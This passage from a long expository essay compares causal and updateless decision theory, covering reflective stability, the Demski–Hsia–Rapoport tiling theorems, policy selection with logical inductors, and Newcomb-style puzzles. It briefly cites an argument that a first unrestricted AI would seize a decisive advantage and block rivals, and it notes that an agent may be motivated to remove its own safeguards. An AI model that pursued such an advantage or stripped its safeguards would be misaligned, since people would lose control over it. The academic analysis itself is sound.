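Cohen had a separate objection, which he admitted conceded a good deal. He argued that if the CDT agent is the first AI of its kind and has no limits on its abilities, it will gain a decisive advantage and make sure that nothing able to challenge it is ever built. He thought even a limited system would have to achieve this to count as a success, and that once we know how to build one that does, a better decision theory adds nothing. This answers the worry about later rivals on Earth, because the first agent could prevent their construction. It is less convincing about an alien AI that already exists out of reach, an example that defenders of LDT have also used.

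### Cohen's case for building a causal agent

Cohen later developed his side of the exchange into an argument for building a CDT agent. Suppose we are writing the code for an agent that will receive observations and choose acts. If our choice of code can affect the world only through those acts, the best we can do for a given utility function is to write a CDT agent. If the code can have other effects, the best choice depends on details of the world that we may not know but that a CDT agent can study. If it finds that some other program would make better use of the same computer, it will shut itself down and start that one. Cohen defines Son-of-CDT as the program that would turn the available energy and hardware into the most utility, so the simplest way to get it is to run a CDT agent and wait for it to make the switch.

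The definition assumes that we measure a program's effects causally. An advocate of UDT could agree that we should run whichever program would produce the most utility, but deny that a CDT agent would pick it. Cohen replied that for people about to write an AI, the causal measure and the UDT advocate's should agree in practice, because they aren't currently in a strange decision problem.

He also considered two ways rivals might define the descendants of a CDT agent when choosing whom to exploit. The first definition includes any agent that came into existence after a CDT agent and has similar goals. CDT humans have existed, so every AI with human goals would be a target. The second includes only agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, along with whatever those agents make on purpose. Some people working on AI probably follow CDT, once did, or had parents who did, so their AI would still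 be a target. On either definition, giving the AI a different decision theory wouldn't protect it.

Cohen called it unfair, by his opponents' own standard, to punish an agent for its ancestry. Yudkowsky and others set aside problems in which somebody simply dislikes a decision theory, such as Arbital's example of Omicron, who hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Punishing an agent for its ancestry is unfair in the same way. But by that standard a rival can fairly exploit an agent that it correctly predicts would give in, because this treatment depends only on how the agent is disposed to behave.

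One critic raised a problem that a CDT agent's successor wouldn't solve. Suppose two AIs run the same decision algorithm in regions of the universe so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Each can use one unit of its resources to produce two units of something the other values, so if both do it, each ends up one unit better off. A UDT agent that knows this makes the trade, but a CDT agent refuses because it would lose one unit without affecting what the other AI does. Its successor refuses for the same reason. This is true for any t, because the agent's choice of successor never affects the other region, so the correlation is never downstream of that choice. The critic argued that if most of the value we could create comes from such trades, building a CDT agent would lose nearly all of it.

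Cohen accepted that his proposal would miss these gains, but he doubted that any agent could obtain them. He said that changing your decision procedure, like any other act, has causal consequences but no logical ones. It changes which algorithm your brain runs but not what any algorithm outputs, and whether a distant world is possible depends on mathematics, which nobody can alter. When the critic pointed out that this reasoning implies defecting against an identical twin, Cohen said that he would defect, though he would rather be someone who didn't.

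The critic agreed that nobody can change mathematics but said he would cooperate anyway. He compared Cohen to a man who says the future is already fixed and then walks off a cliff. In a deterministic world, the act an agent doesn't choose is as impossible as the output its algorithm doesn't return, so CDT also has to reason about fictions. Cohen thought causal counterfactuals were much less fictitious, because his choice of act affects the world but not mathematics.

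## Whether updateless decision theory is stable

A CDT agent that expects to face predictors will, if it can, turn itself into an agent that follows a fixed policy. A UDT agent follows a fixed policy from the start, so it has no such change to make. Under idealised assumptions, this makes UDT reflectively stable. It is much less clear that the result holds for an agent that can't think everything through before it acts.

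### Why a fixed ranking leaves nothing to change

UDT ranks policies by V(π), their value under the agent's prior, counting everything that depends on the policy. Suppose an agent has found the best policy, π*, and at some later history x it considers switching to another policy, ρ. It hasn't discarded any worlds, so it judges the switch by the same V. But "follow π* until x, then follow ρ" is itself a map from histories to acts, so the agent already compared it with π* at the start:

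V(π* until x, then ρ) ≤ V(π*)

The agent therefore expects no gain from switching.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that sees the coin land tails could turn itself into a refuser before Omega collects the $100. An agent with the policy "plan to pay, but become a refuser on tails" never pays, so the policy has an expected value of $0, compared with $4,950 for paying. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers its best map needs no further expected-utility calculations. But the agent would be stable even if it reconsidered, because repeating the calculation would give the same answer.

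The argument assumes that the agent's prior stays fixed. If the prior probability of heads is h, paying Omega is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars, which is positive when h is above about 1%. An agent whose prior changed from h = 50% to h = 0.5% would then refuse to pay, so its earlier self would have gained by preventing the change.

The agent also needs enough computing power to compare every policy. If it examines only some of them, it may later think of a better one and want to switch.

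Finally, its account of logical dependence must be settled. If an agent first regards a program on another machine as unrelated to itself, then works out that the program is its own algorithm in another programming language, it will rank cooperating with that program higher than it did when it chose its policy. *Updateless Decision Theory* calls a robust theory of logical uncertainty essential to fully formalising UDT, partly because the calculation uses the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour.

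An agent can satisfy all these assumptions and still behave badly. Suppose its prior gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden tyrant who will take 1,000,000 units of utility from it unless its policy is to stand still whatever it sees. If there is no tyrant, the agent would gain 500 units by moving about. Standing still avoids an expected loss of 1,000 units and forgoes an expected gain of about 500, so a UDT agent stands still. It will keep doing so however much evidence it sees against the tyrant, because the tyrant would punish a policy of moving in response to that evidence. The agent is stable, but if there is no tyrant, it spends its whole existence standing still for no benefit.

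### Tiling

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove what they believe are the first published theorems on UDT's stability. They say a set of an agent's properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. One motivation for studying tiling is AI safety, since safeguards are of little use in a system that has a motive to remove them.

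Their definition divides an agent into *agent-moments*, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other's choice. A property tiles when earlier agent-moments trust later ones. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent may trust its later self when it can change only one future choice, but not when it can rewrite everything.

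Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent would want to show that whatever its successor proves is true, but Löb's theorem prevents this if the successor uses the same proof system. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle doesn't affect agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

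In their model, a policy maps each observation, which includes the agent's memory, to an act. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a particular way to certain other observations. Each of these acts has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so without any outsider being able to tell.

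These lookalikes let us remove self-modification from any policy π. We replace each self-modifying act with its lookalike, write into the map the responses that act would have forced, and repeat until no self-modification remains. The result is the *effective policy*, eff(π), which behaves the same as π from the outside. Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends with a single answer. They also assume *Policy Fairness*, meaning that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

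Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole map at once. Under Policy Fairness, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof takes any self-modifying policy π and compares it with eff(π). Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, removing self-modification from it changes nothing:

eff(eff(π)) = eff(π)

So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy thus has an equally good alternative that does not self-modify.

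In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, one policy is to rewire yourself in the desert so that you will pay in the city. Another is to go through the same steps without rewiring yourself, and then pay anyway. UDT 1.1 values the two equally, because it will pay if its map prescribes paying. A CDT agent can't use the second policy, since it would keep the money once it reached the city.

Demski and colleagues find their first theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice, so no agent-moment has to trust another. They prefer results that satisfy the *Vingean Principle*, which requires an agent to be able to trust a later self whose exact choices it can't predict. For instance, a chess player can trust a stronger player without knowing which moves she will make.

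### Trusting choices that are still unknown

UDT 1.0 chooses one act at a time and may be uncertain about its other choices, so it is a better candidate for this kind of trust. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, which gives it a reason to self-modify. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again after hearing that this is its second turn. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

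Let g be the probability the agent gives to pressing green on the other turn. Green is then worth 10g dollars and red 5(1 − g) dollars, so the agent presses red if g is below one third. Suppose the first turn has a third button that presses green and forces the agent to press green on the second turn too. That button is worth $10 whatever g is, so an agent that was about to press red would choose to modify itself by pressing it.

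Demski and colleagues' second theorem rules this out by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own act in the same situation. Suppose the agent strictly preferred a self-modifying act. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy that results would be equally good, so the ordinary act it prescribes would look just as good as the self-modifying one, contradicting the strict preference. Demski and colleagues themselves object that the agent trusts itself here only because of a bold assumption that its decisions are good.

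The third theorem requires the agent to reason about how it decides. The agent knows that it will choose by UDT 1.0 in another situation, which we can call "there", but needn't know which act it will choose. It may now take an act here that forces exactly one choice there, and this forced choice can't be a further self-modification. The proof shows that the forcing act is worth no more than the best ordinary act:

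1. By a more detailed fairness assumption, the forcing act is worth the same as its lookalike here together with the forced choice there.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act here and any act there.
3. The agent expects to do at least this well if it takes the best ordinary act here and leaves its later self to pick its part of the best combination.
4. By a coordination assumption, the later self picks the same act when it considers only its own situation.
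5. The agent knows that this is how UDT 1.0 chooses, so the value in step 4 is simply the value of the best ordinary act here.

An agent with these beliefs has no reason to constrain its own choice. The argument depends heavily on step 3, because that step requires the agent to judge the quality of a choice it hasn't yet worked out. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that this requirement comes close to violating the Vingean Principle.

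They also describe the limits on self-modification as severe and hope to relax them, but expect some to remain for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself is a good idea, because at any finite time some of the consequences are still to come.

### Learning by thinking

In all these theorems, the agent judges everything by one prior. This is demanding for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, since it can improve its beliefs just by thinking.

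Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a theory that Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016. A *logical inductor* is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a market where simple programs bet on which statements will turn out to be true, and each statement's price is its probability. After enough trading, the inductor assigns a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7 if it can't practically calculate the digit, but its early prices can be almost anything.

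A UDT agent that fixed its policy by these early prices would commit itself more or less at random. But if it waits until the prices are sensible, it may have learned too much. Suppose Omega replaces its coin with the parity of the millionth digit of π and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each parity a probability of 1/2 and values a policy of paying at $4,950. An agent that chooses its policy after learning that the digit is odd refuses to pay. Its earlier self would have wanted to bind it to pay, so the agent isn't stable.

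Demski and colleagues argue that updatelessness doesn't always mean disregarding evidence. In their variation of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails. The coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. In one version, Omega pays if the agent would have given up the $10 *after seeing those same tosses*. The best policy is to estimate the probability of heads from the tosses and pay the $10 if that probability is below 10/11. An agent that updated on the tosses would want to commit itself to the same policy.

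In the other version, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of giving up the $10, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The best policy is then always to give up the $10. Doing so after a particular run of tosses costs at most $10 times the probability of that run, and it raises Omega's expected payment by $50 times the same probability, because tails has a prior probability of 1/2.

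So a UDT agent uses evidence in the ordinary way unless its choice in one branch affects the probability of that branch or what happens in other branches. This is the screening-off condition applied to one observation at a time. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat mathematical discoveries similarly, so that a terrible starting point would do less damage.

It is hard to say what counts as a mathematical observation. Demski and colleagues treat the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, because thinking harder about a problem does more than add facts to a list. A UDT agent then needs probabilities for its future states of belief. But at any time a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any of those statements, so it would have no probability itself. Sam Eisenstat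 has proposed a way to extend the inductor's beliefs to these very long statements, so that its changes in belief count as Bayesian updates. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about what follows from its acts in each state. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further conditions would supply these beliefs and allow a stability theorem.

### Choosing a policy early and using it late

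Demski's earlier post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) explores a more direct compromise. The agent first runs its logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n. It uses its beliefs at that stage to choose a policy, which is a program that turns its later beliefs into an act. It then runs the inductor for the full n steps and gives the results to the program. The agent also occasionally chooses a policy at random, so that it can learn how different policies turn out.

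With a mathematical coin, this agent pays Omega if it can't calculate the result of the coin by step f(n). The method also handles the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. A naive agent simulates the predictor, finds out whether she has filled the opaque box, and takes both boxes because it now knows their contents. She can foresee this even with her limited computing power, so she leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that selects its policy early enough does so with a calculation that she can reproduce. It chooses to take only the opaque box, she works this out and fills the box, and the agent gets the million.

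In another example, a programmer wants someone to plant flowers. She examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if she can predict that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to not existing. Once it knows it exists, it has no further reason to plant. Under policy selection, the agent can commit to planting only if it chooses its policy before concluding that it exists.

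The method doesn't determine f. If f grows slowly, the agent can remain updateless about easier calculations, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies and has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method a dirty trick for this reason.

It seems to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge for every f that keeps growing. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but if the agent crosses only because of a random choice, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only at random, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent therefore stays put and gets 5. With a slower f, it only finds the proof later. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in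 a comment.

Demski thought a chosen policy would probably have little reason to replace itself with another that ran equally fast, because it could consult the inductor about what the other policy would do and then do the same. But the agent is locked into its choice of policy, and Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to bind its later self.

Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which even earlier beliefs decide how the agent should use its intermediate beliefs to choose an act. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, replied that extra stages better protect the agent from learning too much but also give its silliest beliefs more influence. He thinks this trade-off is unavoidable because an agent can't know which facts it would be better not to update on until it has thought about them, unless it was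 lucky enough to start with the right prior.

### Deferring to an earlier self

*UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts that a writer called Diffractor began in 2024, proposes judging different effects of an act from different moments, instead of picking one moment at which to fix the policy.

An agent has reason to let its later selves decide, because they know more. Suppose two acts each look worth 5 now, but further thought will show that one is worth 10 and the other nothing. Choosing now is worth 5, and waiting is worth 10. But a later self may ignore the benefits of having been predictable. In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, Diffractor proposes that the agent defer to the most recent of its selves that could still make a commitment and hadn't yet seen the effect in question.

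For ordinary effects on the future, that is the present self. For the effect of paying on whether the driver offers a lift, it is the self in the desert. For the effect of paying Omega on what happens after heads, it is the last self that didn't know how the coin would land. The method then adds a correction for mistakes that an earlier self expected later selves to make.

The agent adds these judgements together, so an earlier commitment can be outweighed. For example, the agent might break a promise that was worth keeping to save one life if breaking it would save the world. An earlier self also doesn't need to know exactly how an act helps in other situations. It can estimate, for instance, that refusing to reveal secrets tends to help. This greatly reduces what the agent has to keep track of, although the amount still grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

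Diffractor's case for waiting assumes that the agent expects its later self to value an act at least as highly as the agent now values committing to it. Diffractor calls this assumption dubious. It fails against a simple opponent who backs down on seeing a commitment but can't foresee what the agent will decide later, because committing early is then worth more than making the same choice afterwards.

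Diffractor hadn't managed to make the method work with a logical inductor. According to the sequence's introduction, the full algorithm will appear in the eighth of ten posts, but by December 2025 the page listed only five.

### What complete stability would cost

Soto argues that an agent that maximises expected value can guarantee complete stability only by deciding everything by its present prior and keeping that prior for ever. If it leaves itself free to adopt a new standard later, its present self may want to prevent the change.

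He doubts that real agents work like this or would end up this way. We are updateless in some local ways, such as wanting to punish wrongdoers even when punishment does no further good, but he sees our minds as collections of heuristics without a single prior. It also isn't clear how someone's present state of mind could settle what they will do in every future situation. For example, a chess player may plan a move and later find that the rules forbid it.

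Soto thinks a slowly learning version of policy selection describes real agents better. A small, slow part of the agent recommends policies, and a larger, faster part carries them out. The agent might pay Omega for years because its slow part endorses paying, then stop when that part no longer endorses it. Such an agent would be fairly stable over short periods but not forever. Someone might prefer this because, unlike the agent trapped by its belief in a tyrant, a slow learner could eventually stop standing still.

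### Environments that punish a decision rule

Even an agent with a perfect prior and unlimited computing power can have a reason to abandon UDT. Suppose a judge will inspect an agent tomorrow and destroy it if it uses UDT. The agent assigns utility 10 to surviving and 0 to being destroyed. If it turns itself into a lookup table of the acts UDT would have chosen, the judge will spare it, so UDT recommends the change.

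We can construct a similar judge for any rule that gives weight to the agent's survival, including CDT, so no such rule is stable in every environment. A single judge could threaten all of them by destroying every agent that keeps its rule overnight.

Policy Fairness excludes these judges because they treat two agents differently even though both behave the same way. Demski and colleagues take the underlying idea of a *fair* problem from Yudkowsky. A fair problem can punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk somewhere else, but not for running on a particular kind of processor, being written in C++ instead of Python, or the details of how it thinks. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor rewards any agent that would take one box, however it reaches that decision.

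So whether a rule is stable depends on what the environment can respond to. The table covers only agents that have accurate beliefs and perfect memory and can compute without using up resources. The UDT agent must also meet the conditions of the first theorem.

| What the environment responds to | CDT | UDT 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the agent's acts | No gain from changing | No gain from changing |
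| What the agent would do in any situation | Can gain, if the response comes after the change | No gain from changing |
| How the agent makes its decisions | Can gain, if the response comes after the change | Can gain |

An environment can be unfair even if no one in it dislikes a decision theory. When computation uses up valuable resources, an agent and a lookup table of its acts have the same policy but use different amounts of those resources. Policy Fairness therefore fails, and even a UDT agent has a reason to replace parts of itself with something that uses fewer resources.

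## Whether instability counts against causal decision theory

Critics of CDT treat its instability as a reason to think the theory is wrong. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A correct theory of rational choice would endorse its own use.
2. CDT does not endorse its own use.
3. So CDT is not the correct theory of rational choice.

Both premises need qualification. Critics have to limit the first to fair problems, because a judge who punishes agents for their decision rule can give any agent a reason to abandon its rule. The second is true only of agents with certain beliefs, because a CDT agent that expects nothing to respond to its decision rule will keep that rule.

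Given both limits, the argument is about cases like Joyce's psychologist, who predicts on Friday whether the agent will accept his $1,000 on Monday. A CDT agent would gain $999,000 by changing itself on Thursday so that it refuses the money on Monday. Critics say that an agent following the correct theory would gain nothing by changing itself, because it would refuse anyway.

### Why a correct theory might have to endorse itself

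Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a theory that recommends that agents stop using it deserves some credit for exposing its own flaws. But they want to keep the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses, and CDT fails that test because its own calculations favour switching to a different procedure.

They also argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though you had. Commitments take foresight and sometimes money, and an agent that acts as it would have committed itself to act gets the benefit of commitment without needing either.

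Their last argument is that everyone, including a causal decision theorist, should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. They add that if CDT were correct, her parents would have a reason to hide decision theory textbooks from her, in case reading them made her rational and she did worse as a result.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from commitment gets its force from this argument from utility. The case for self-endorsement therefore depends partly on the complaint that one-boxers are richer, which two-boxers already answer by saying that one-boxers had better options. Self-endorsement adds that on Thursday the CDT agent itself prefers the other rule. But on Thursday the agent is evaluating the act of installing a rule, and its preference doesn't imply that refusing the money on Monday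 is better than accepting it. To conclude that, a critic has to assume that a correct theory ranks the same behaviour the same way whenever the agent considers it.

### Different advice on different days

Some causal decision theorists reject that assumption. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess holds that temporal inconsistency can be rational, and Joyce said the same in a 2015 conversation. On this view the first premise is false, because the agent can influence the psychologist on Thursday but not on Monday, and a theory about how to use one's powers should recommend different actions when those powers change.

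The principle about commitment also has a counterexample, which Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. Last year you could have filled in a form that gave you a $100 discount. Filling in the form and then joining would have gained you $50, so it was rational to commit yourself. But you can't remember whether you did, and you give it a probability of p. Joining now is worth

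50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars

If p is 0.3, joining loses you $20 on average, so you shouldn't behave as though you had filled in the form.

A critic of CDT can accept this and narrow the principle. The gym gives its discount to people who sign a form and doesn't predict what they will do, so acting as though you had committed yourself gets you no discount. The driver in the desert offers the lift based on a prediction of whether the passenger will pay, so a passenger who would pay gets the lift without signing anything. The gym case is therefore a counterexample to the principle as Yudkowsky and Soares word it, but the principle could still hold in the cases they care about, where someone predicts what the agent will do.

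### The best disposition and the best act

Parfit gave a more general reason to reject the first premise, using a story that Barnett retells. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If the man hands over the gold inside, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, since they could give the police the number of his car. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, and starts begging the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

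Parfit thought that any plausible theory would approve of taking the drug. If so, it can be rational to make yourself irrational, and a theory need not be false just because it implies that people should stop following it. Which disposition is best to have is then a separate question from which act is best, and CDT may be right about both. It implies that the agent should become a refuser on Thursday and should accept the money on Monday. Parfit similarly recommends taking the drug but still calls the drugged man's behaviour irrational.

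Barnett agrees about the drug but denies that what the man does afterwards is irrational. Suppose the robber has driven off and the man could now write down the car's number. Under CDT, he should write it down, because the danger has passed. But the robber left the family alive only because he expected the man not to do this, so leaving the number unrecorded is part of the best plan. An agent that chooses by its best policy would leave it unrecorded with or without the drug. That agent still needs the drug as a signal, because the robber can't read its policy, whereas a CDT agent needs the drug both as a signal and to control its later behaviour.

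Parfit's story shows that the first premise is too strong if it covers every case in which others respond to the agent, since even a UDT agent would take the drug. Demski and colleagues' stability theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that every self-modification has a lookalike that convinces outsiders equally well, and Parfit stipulates that the man cannot merely pretend. The story doesn't settle whether an act can be irrational when it belongs to the best available plan, which one-boxers and two-boxers also disagree about.

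### Whether predictors reward irrationality

David Lewis answered the question "why ain'cha rich?" by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares report that he and the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper thought Newcomblike problems unfairly punish rational behaviour. Once critics limit the argument to fair problems, giving this reply means denying the second premise. On this view, the CDT agent abandons its rule on Thursday only because someone is about to penalise rational people, just as it would if a judge were coming to destroy them.

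Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad theories, such as one where a predictor pays only agents that choose alphabetically. But we already know from other problems that choosing alphabetically is foolish. They argue that we have no such independent evidence against one-boxing, so calling it irrational assumes what the two-boxer has to prove. Newcomb's problem also counts as fair by their standard.

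The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon who fills the boxes gives the million to agents disposed to take both boxes. He thinks the two cases look "completely analogous". Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar mind reader, who pays agents she predicts *would* two-box in Newcomb's problem, and call her unfair because she pays for behaviour in a different problem. If Schwarz's demon instead pays for two-boxing in the problem he has set, every theory recommends taking both boxes and collecting $1,001,000.

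But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in their notion of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This person responds only to behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is unfair but have no general definition that excludes it. Without one, a causal decision theorist can reasonably say that the line between fair and unfair problems has been drawn to suit one-boxers.

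CDT can also be defended by attributing its agents' poor results to their circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that if a rule leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. On this principle, the low winnings of CDT agents in Newcomb's problem would not count against CDT if the agents had no chance to commit themselves before the prediction. Meacham suggests rejecting the principle, partly because it would affect many other debates in decision theory. According to Barnett, Meacham thinks it regrettable when a theory's followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act. This is a milder criticism than calling CDT false, and it seems easier to defend. One can regret that a theory leads people to pay for commitments without concluding that it misjudges what they do when they have made none.

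### Losing money over a sequence of choices

Separately, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018) that some sequences of choices guarantee a loss for agents that simply follow CDT from one choice to the next. His 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* contains a case called Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz works through in a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

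The transparent box is empty this time. The opaque box holds $100 if an almost infallible predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. After choosing, but before the opaque box is opened, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not, while a bet that it was wrong wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if not.

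| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

An agent that can foresee its own choices first chooses how to bet. If a is its probability that the prediction was right, betting on a right prediction is worth 100a − 75 dollars and betting against it is worth 75 − 100a, so the first bet is better whenever a is above 75%. The agent trusts the predictor, so it will bet that she was right. Let q be its probability, when it chooses the boxes, that she expected one-boxing. One-boxing is then worth 200q − 75 dollars and two-boxing is worth 25, so the agent prefers one-boxing if q is above one half. Since q will be high if the agent expects to one-box and low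 if it expects to two-box, CDT seems to allow either choice.

Whichever choice the agent makes, another plan would have paid $50 more. Two-boxing and betting against the predictor beats one-boxing and betting on her in both columns, and one-boxing and betting against her beats two-boxing and betting on her. In the second comparison, the agent is certain to get $25 when the other plan was certain to pay $75. If everybody had to pay $50 to take part, the agent would lose $25 when the other plan would have gained it $25.

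Ahmed uses this against the main argument for two-boxing, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would have left you better off. He thinks that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences. CDT violates the principle for sequences, so in his view CDT's defenders have no good reason to rely on it for single acts.

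### Plans to choose and plans to carry out

Schwarz answers that the principle for single acts is to make the most of what you control now. At the first stage the agent controls only which boxes it takes, and it should treat its later bet like somebody else's act. Few people would call either player in a Prisoner's Dilemma irrational just because the two could have done better together. And in Newcomb Insurance, an agent that one-boxes and then bets on the predictor can't improve its result by changing either choice alone. If it expects that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, taking both boxes instead would reduce its payoff from $125 to $25, and changing the bet would reduce it to $75. It would have to change both choices to get $175, and it never controls both at once.

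He admits that a puzzle remains, because the agent's aims stay the same and it learns nothing surprising between the two stages. He responds by distinguishing two properties of a plan. A plan is rational to *choose* if choosing it would be rational in an imaginary problem where the options are whole plans. It is rational to *carry out* if, at each stage, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes.

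The plan that is rational to choose can differ from the choices that are rational when faced separately. In a variant from Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, the agent may also toss a fair coin to decide which boxes to take, and the predictor foresees a decision to toss the coin but not how it lands. The only plan that is rational to choose is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. But on the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an agent facing the choices separately should one-box and bet that the predictor was right, which gets it $125. On this version, the agent should consider only the options that look best to an agent that expects to choose them, and take the one with the highest expected payoff. A more permissive version that allows any of those options would also let the agent carry out the coin-tossing plan.

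So an agent that can fix both choices together does worse here than one that can't. Schwarz explains that its options are worse because the predictor is less likely to fill the box for an agent with that control. Anyone who demands that the two kinds of plan always match overlooks this difference in options.

### Whether the two charges have the same source

An agent can gain by changing its rule in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has yet to respond. In Newcomb Insurance, she has finished before the agent's first choice, so no new rule could influence her. The agent loses there because it treats its choice of boxes in two different ways. It holds the prediction fixed while choosing, as CDT requires, but when it bets, it treats the same choice as excellent evidence of what she predicted. Richter's traveller, who keeps turning round between Damascus and Aleppo, makes the same switch.

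Ahmed traces the problem to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, from which they ignore connections that any observer can see. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a man who knows that Death has perfectly predicted where he will be tomorrow. He values survival at $1,000,000, and for $1 he can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Using it to choose a city would give him a 50% chance of surviving. A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed while it compares the cities, so it calculates as if it already had at least a 50% chance of surviving without the coin. It therefore declines the coin, even though it believes that it will die without it.

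Ahmed therefore charges CDT with a different fault, though both faults arise from the separation CDT makes between an act and its causes. The one Ahmed describes also gives an agent an incentive to bind itself. Suppose a CDT agent is about to one-box in Newcomb Insurance when it unexpectedly gets a chance to fix both its choices, and the predictor hadn't foreseen that chance. The agent would pay up to $50 to commit itself to two-boxing and betting against the predictor.

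The agent could avoid the loss by remembering its past acts as interventions, as required by the proof that expectimax finds the best policy. It would then keep q fixed throughout and would never follow a plan that another plan beats in both columns. But this remedy is unattractive, because if q is above one half, the agent takes both boxes and then bets that a predictor it knows to be almost infallible has made a mistake. It nearly always loses $25 overall, whereas an agent that violates Ahmed's principle for sequences by taking one box and betting that the predictor was right nearly always gets $125. An evidential agent also violates the principle in this way, but evidential decision theorists never relied on it.

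A commenter on Schwarz's post describes a case that is harder to excuse. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with, and has left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and put an invoice for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent has picked A and thinks it will keep it with probability x. The expected value of keeping A is 100x − 100 dollars and that of swapping is 100x − 60, so the agent swaps whatever x is. The predictor foresaw this, so the agent pays $60 for an empty box that it could have picked for nothing. The same happens whichever box it picks first.

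Schwarz's point about control still applies, since at each stage the agent does the best it can with what it controls. But he called the case worrying and said he needed to work through it more slowly. This case resembles Newcomb's problem more closely than the insurance case does, because an agent that could convince the predictor in advance that it would keep its box would save the $60.

The charge may also apply to CDT's rivals. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (December 2024) argues that under the epistemic assumptions behind these charges, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge, and that evidential decision theory faces it too. If that is right, inconsistency over a sequence of choices can't by itself decide between CDT and its rivals, and anyone who makes the charge must say which of the postulates or assumptions to give up.

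### Meacham's cohesive theory

Several philosophers have tried to remove CDT's instability while keeping its account of cause and effect, or at least leaving room for it. Meacham proposes choosing a complete strategy for all decision problems at once, and ranking strategies by the agent's *initial credences*. These are the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence whatsoever. It may be unsure what they are, so the theory averages over the candidates:

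value(π) = Σ P(c) · Σ c(o : π) · U(o)

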